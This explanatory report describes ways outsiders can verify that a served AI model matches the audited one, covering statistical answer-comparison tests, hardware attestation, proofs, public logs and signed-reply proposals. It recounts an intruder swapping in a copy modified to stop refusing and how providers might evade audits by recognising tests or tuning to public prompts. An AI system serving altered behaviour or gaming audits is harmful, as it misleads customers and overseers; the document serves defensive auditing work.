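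## Checking that the audited model is the one being served

An audit describes one version of a model in one set-up. If either changes later, the audit's result may no longer hold, and nobody outside the company can tell from the model's name that anything has changed.

On 8 November 2026, an intruder replaced a model that the hosting company Prime Intellect was serving as "deepseek-v4.1-flash". According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the replacement was a publicly available copy that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests, and it was served to some customers for 53 hours. In the company's tests, the copy's scores on two capability benchmarks were unaffected, but refusals on a set of 100 harmful prompts fell from 98 to 1. An audit of the model's refusals on 7 November, even if accurate, would not have applied to the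 model some customers were using the next day. A change log would not have recorded the replacement, because the company did not make the change.

A security report on ordinary software can give a file's hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes, so a reader can check whether she has the version in the report. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that AI audits need something similar. They tested whether the "system fingerprint" would work, a code that OpenAI returned with its replies and described as identifying the configuration that had answered. Over two months, they sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six model names and received between 37 and 223 different codes per name. The lowest count came from a dated snapshot.

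An auditor cannot use the code to identify the system she tested, because no code appeared in as many as a fifth of the replies for any model name. A new code doesn't show that the answers changed, since a routine server update might produce one, and OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code covers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider can look for a substitution by comparing answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only black-box access to the endpoint and a trusted reference. The reference can be a downloaded model that the auditor runs herself, or answers she saved from the same endpoint earlier. The test has three steps:

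1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts to the reference and the endpoint, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
2. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
3. Calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference if both sets came from the same model.

The similarity of two answers, *k*, is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is the average similarity within the reference's answers, plus the average similarity within the endpoint's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two:

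*D* = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, *z* and *z*′ are two endpoint answers, and E means "the average of". If the same model produced all the answers, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero.

Suppose an auditor uses one prompt and collects four answers from each source. The reference returns "Give 5 mg" every time, and the endpoint returns "Take 5 mg" every time. If each word counts as a token, two answers from the same source match in three positions, and two from different sources match in two. So *D* = 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2.

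To see whether this could be chance, she considers all 70 ways of dividing the eight answers into two groups of four. Only two of these separate the wordings completely, giving a distance of 2. The other 68 give 0.25 or less. A distance this large would therefore occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time (2 ÷ 70). That meets the 5 per cent threshold that Gao and colleagues used in simulations, but she would need more answers to meet the 1 per cent threshold they used for commercial endpoints.

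The dose is the same in both sets, so the example also shows that a detectable difference may not matter to the hospital. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distance and accuracy on programming problems.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked models, so it typically missed almost a quarter of them. It was much worse at distinguishing weights stored in 32 bits from the same weights stored in 16 bits.

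Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the originals. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, even though they accepted any that matched the model at either 32 or 16 bits. Perplexity's four endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

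The outputs of one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Perplexity might have swapped the model, or it might have used a different sampling setting, which could explain why the endpoint's answers varied less than the original's. Examining every number in Meta's downloadable weights would not have revealed that these 11 endpoints behaved differently, so inspecting a copy of a model does not prove that a company is serving it.

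### Cheaper tests and harder cases

A company that recognises a test could use the real model for the test and a cheaper one for everybody else. Asking the same question repeatedly makes a test easier to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that avoids such patterns. The auditor sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the company's endpoint once and runs the genuine model on it many times herself. She then ranks the endpoint's reply among the genuine model's replies by a score, such as how probable its words are. If the models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to take any rank. If its replies keep ranking near one end, they probably came from another model.

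The cost of repeated checks matters too, because an endpoint can change the day after it passes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which a model scores two possible first words almost equally. Even at the setting that should always select the highest-scoring token, such a prompt might produce "yes" on some tries and "no" on others. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. The auditor finds five such prompts and later sends each one three times.

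This method scored 0.9 on models that the researchers had deliberately altered, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. A version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

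The method has several limits. The researchers found suitable prompts on only about three quarters of the endpoints they searched. An alarm does not show whether the company changed the weights or just updated its server software. And because the method compares an endpoint with its own past, it cannot detect that a company served the wrong model from the start.

An auditor checking a reseller can use the developer's official endpoint as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares what the two endpoints can recall at the edge of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The 16 comparisons are only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a test with a rate of 10 per cent would pass all of them almost one time in five.

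A company that sends only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Out of 200 replies, about 180 are genuine, so the averages hardly change. Honest companies also differ in the default instructions they add and in their temperature (the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens). *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model. It adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still very surprising. In one setting, more than five such replies in 200 counted as evidence of substitution.

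Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest endpoints and on artificial mixtures of real replies. When a tenth of 200 requests were substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. In the same comparison, the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues detected no substitutions. But Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests and required them to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings, which neither was designed to do.

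The method also made mistakes in both directions:

- The worst false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint was 6.9 per cent, although most were below 1 per cent. At the worst rate, a hospital that ran the test every month would have a better than even chance of a false alarm within a year.
- It almost never caught the previous version of one model, served from the developer's own platform, when the replies were long.
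- Endpoints that had compressed the weights to four bits passed on short replies.
- It flagged one company in 79 to 99 per cent of audits for adding its own instructions, even though the company's documentation said that it did so.

The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so a hospital could not use it on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

A pass is always weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not prove a reseller is serving the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a company could tune a new model to match the old one on the prompts it expects. They suggest that auditors publish some prompts so that other people can repeat the check, and keep the rest secret and replace them regularly.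 If only the secret prompts show a change, the company may have tuned its model to the public ones.

### Evidence that needs the company's help

Outsiders can run these tests without permission. Stronger evidence usually requires the company to change how it runs or documents its service.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What one must still trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of answers | Replies to the test prompts resemble the reference model's | The reference, and that the company treats test prompts like any others | Cents to a dollar per audit |
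| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded software and weights with particular hashes | The chip's maker, the measured software, and the chip's physical security | Special hardware and set-up |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced this output | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Much more computing than the answer itself |
| Public log | The company published an entry and has not altered it since | That somebody reads the log, and that everybody sees the same one | Constant monitoring |
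| Signed reply | The company claimed that a named model wrote this text | The company's honesty | One signature per reply |

Attestation relies on a chip with a protected area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. When the machine starts, the chip signs a measurement, typically a hash, of the loaded software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote user can check what is running before trusting it with data.

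*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to a model whose weights are secret. For the hospital, the process could work like this:

1. An auditor tests the model and certifies its score together with the hash of its weights.
2. The company starts its server, and the chip measures the server's software, which is open source.
3. That software hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to the signed evidence.
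4. The hospital's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the certificate before sending any notes.

The hospital can trust the reported hash because anyone can read the code that computes it. From the hash, the hospital learns that the loaded model is the one with the certified score, but not how the model works or why it misses a dose of insulin. Checking a model's identity and inspecting its internals are therefore separate tasks, and a company can allow one without the other.

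Running such a system slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) saves more time by hashing the weights only once, at start-up. Setting up the system takes more work. In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that the infrastructure for managing the necessary keys did not yet exist for AI systems.

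Attestation covers only what the chip or the measured software records. If the company adds its hidden instructions on another machine, it can edit them without changing the evidence. Physical access is also a weakness, because the company being checked usually has the machine in its own building. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from such protected areas by attaching equipment to a server's memory. A hash is also stricter than most customers need, since even a harmless correction to one weight changes it. The hospital would then know that the old audit no longer applies, but not whether the new model is any worse.

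### Proof without special hardware

The zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed for public agencies could in principle show that the audited weights produced each reply. Customers would not have to trust a chip, but someone would still have to confirm that the company had committed to the weights the auditor tested.

Such cryptographic proofs require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still found existing proof systems too computationally demanding for large models, and proposed ones that need less. For now, such proofs would be more practical for an occasional disputed decision than for every summary a hospital requests.

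### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for each release and records its measurement in a public log. Before the phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Researchers can download the same software and examine it on a Mac.

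This ensures that the running software matches the inspected copy, provided that the hardware works as Apple describes. Users must still trust Apple a great deal, because it designs the chips, operates the servers and writes the software that the phone uses to check them. But to run a version that secretly kept people's data, Apple would have to either put that version in the log, where researchers could find it, or defeat its own hardware's protections. Apple also gave up some convenience, including the remote access that engineers normally use to repair a faulty server.

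The system was designed for privacy, so researchers mainly check what happens to users' data. A user cannot learn from the system whether this month's model summarises her messages better than last month's.

Apple calls the requirement "verifiable transparency", using the word in its governance sense. The phone makes all these checks without the user noticing, so they are also transparent in the computing sense.

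### Certificate Transparency

Apple's log follows an older idea from the web, Certificate Transparency, whose name also uses "transparency" in the governance sense. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority, which vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted it, and Google had no list it could check for certificates it hadn't requested.

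Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs that anyone can search, and major browsers reject new certificates without evidence that they were submitted. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover a certificate for its own domain that Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued without permission.

The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but cannot remove or change old ones without detection. A log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any entry would change this final hash. To prove that a certificate is among a million entries, the log needs to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing it takes to reduce a million hashes to one. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's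 entries in the same order.

A log does not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if someone checks it. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so those who monitor logs need to compare the versions they see.

An AI company could keep such a log of its models. Each entry would give a date, a model name and a hash of the weights, and auditors would cite the hash in their reports. The company could not backdate a change or delete the entry for an embarrassing version. But it could log one model and serve another, so customers would also need attestation to confirm that the replies they receive come from the logged model.

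### Proposals for a verifiable model identity

Several proposals from 2026 would attach a signed statement to each reply. The most detailed, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), borrows from the system that lets email programs check which domain sent a message. To make the seal, the company signs the exact text of the reply together with the model's name, the company's identity and the time. A public register lists the company's keys and the addresses from which it serves its models. The hospital's software would look up the key, check the signature, and confirm that the reply came from a listed address. If the company has declared that it seals every reply, the software would reject any reply without a seal.

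This would expose an impostor, or a middleman who altered a summary on its way to the hospital, but not a company that lies about its own model. Flores writes that a seal "is not evidence that the named model actually performed the computation". But a false seal would give the hospital signed evidence of what the company had claimed, which could be useful in a contract dispute.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so its publication does not imply that the organisation supports it. Flores reissued it four days later as *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*.

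*AEX* (Guan, 2026) addresses a different problem by proposing signatures for checking whether a reply corresponds to the request the customer sent. These signatures would work with existing APIs, including those that pass requests through several companies.

*The line in the response object*, an essay first published on the technology site MarkTechPost, proposes that each reply carry a signed record of the model's name, its numerical precision, and hashes of its weights and hidden instructions. A company's signature alone would not be enough. The signing key would have to depend on hardware attestation, so that a company could not name one model and run another without defeating the hardware.

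The hash of the instructions would be especially useful to customers. If the company edited its hidden instructions, the hospital would see a new hash and know to retest the service, though the instructions would stay secret. But the essay's list leaves out safety filters and the rules for choosing between models, so the hospital could still miss a change to either.
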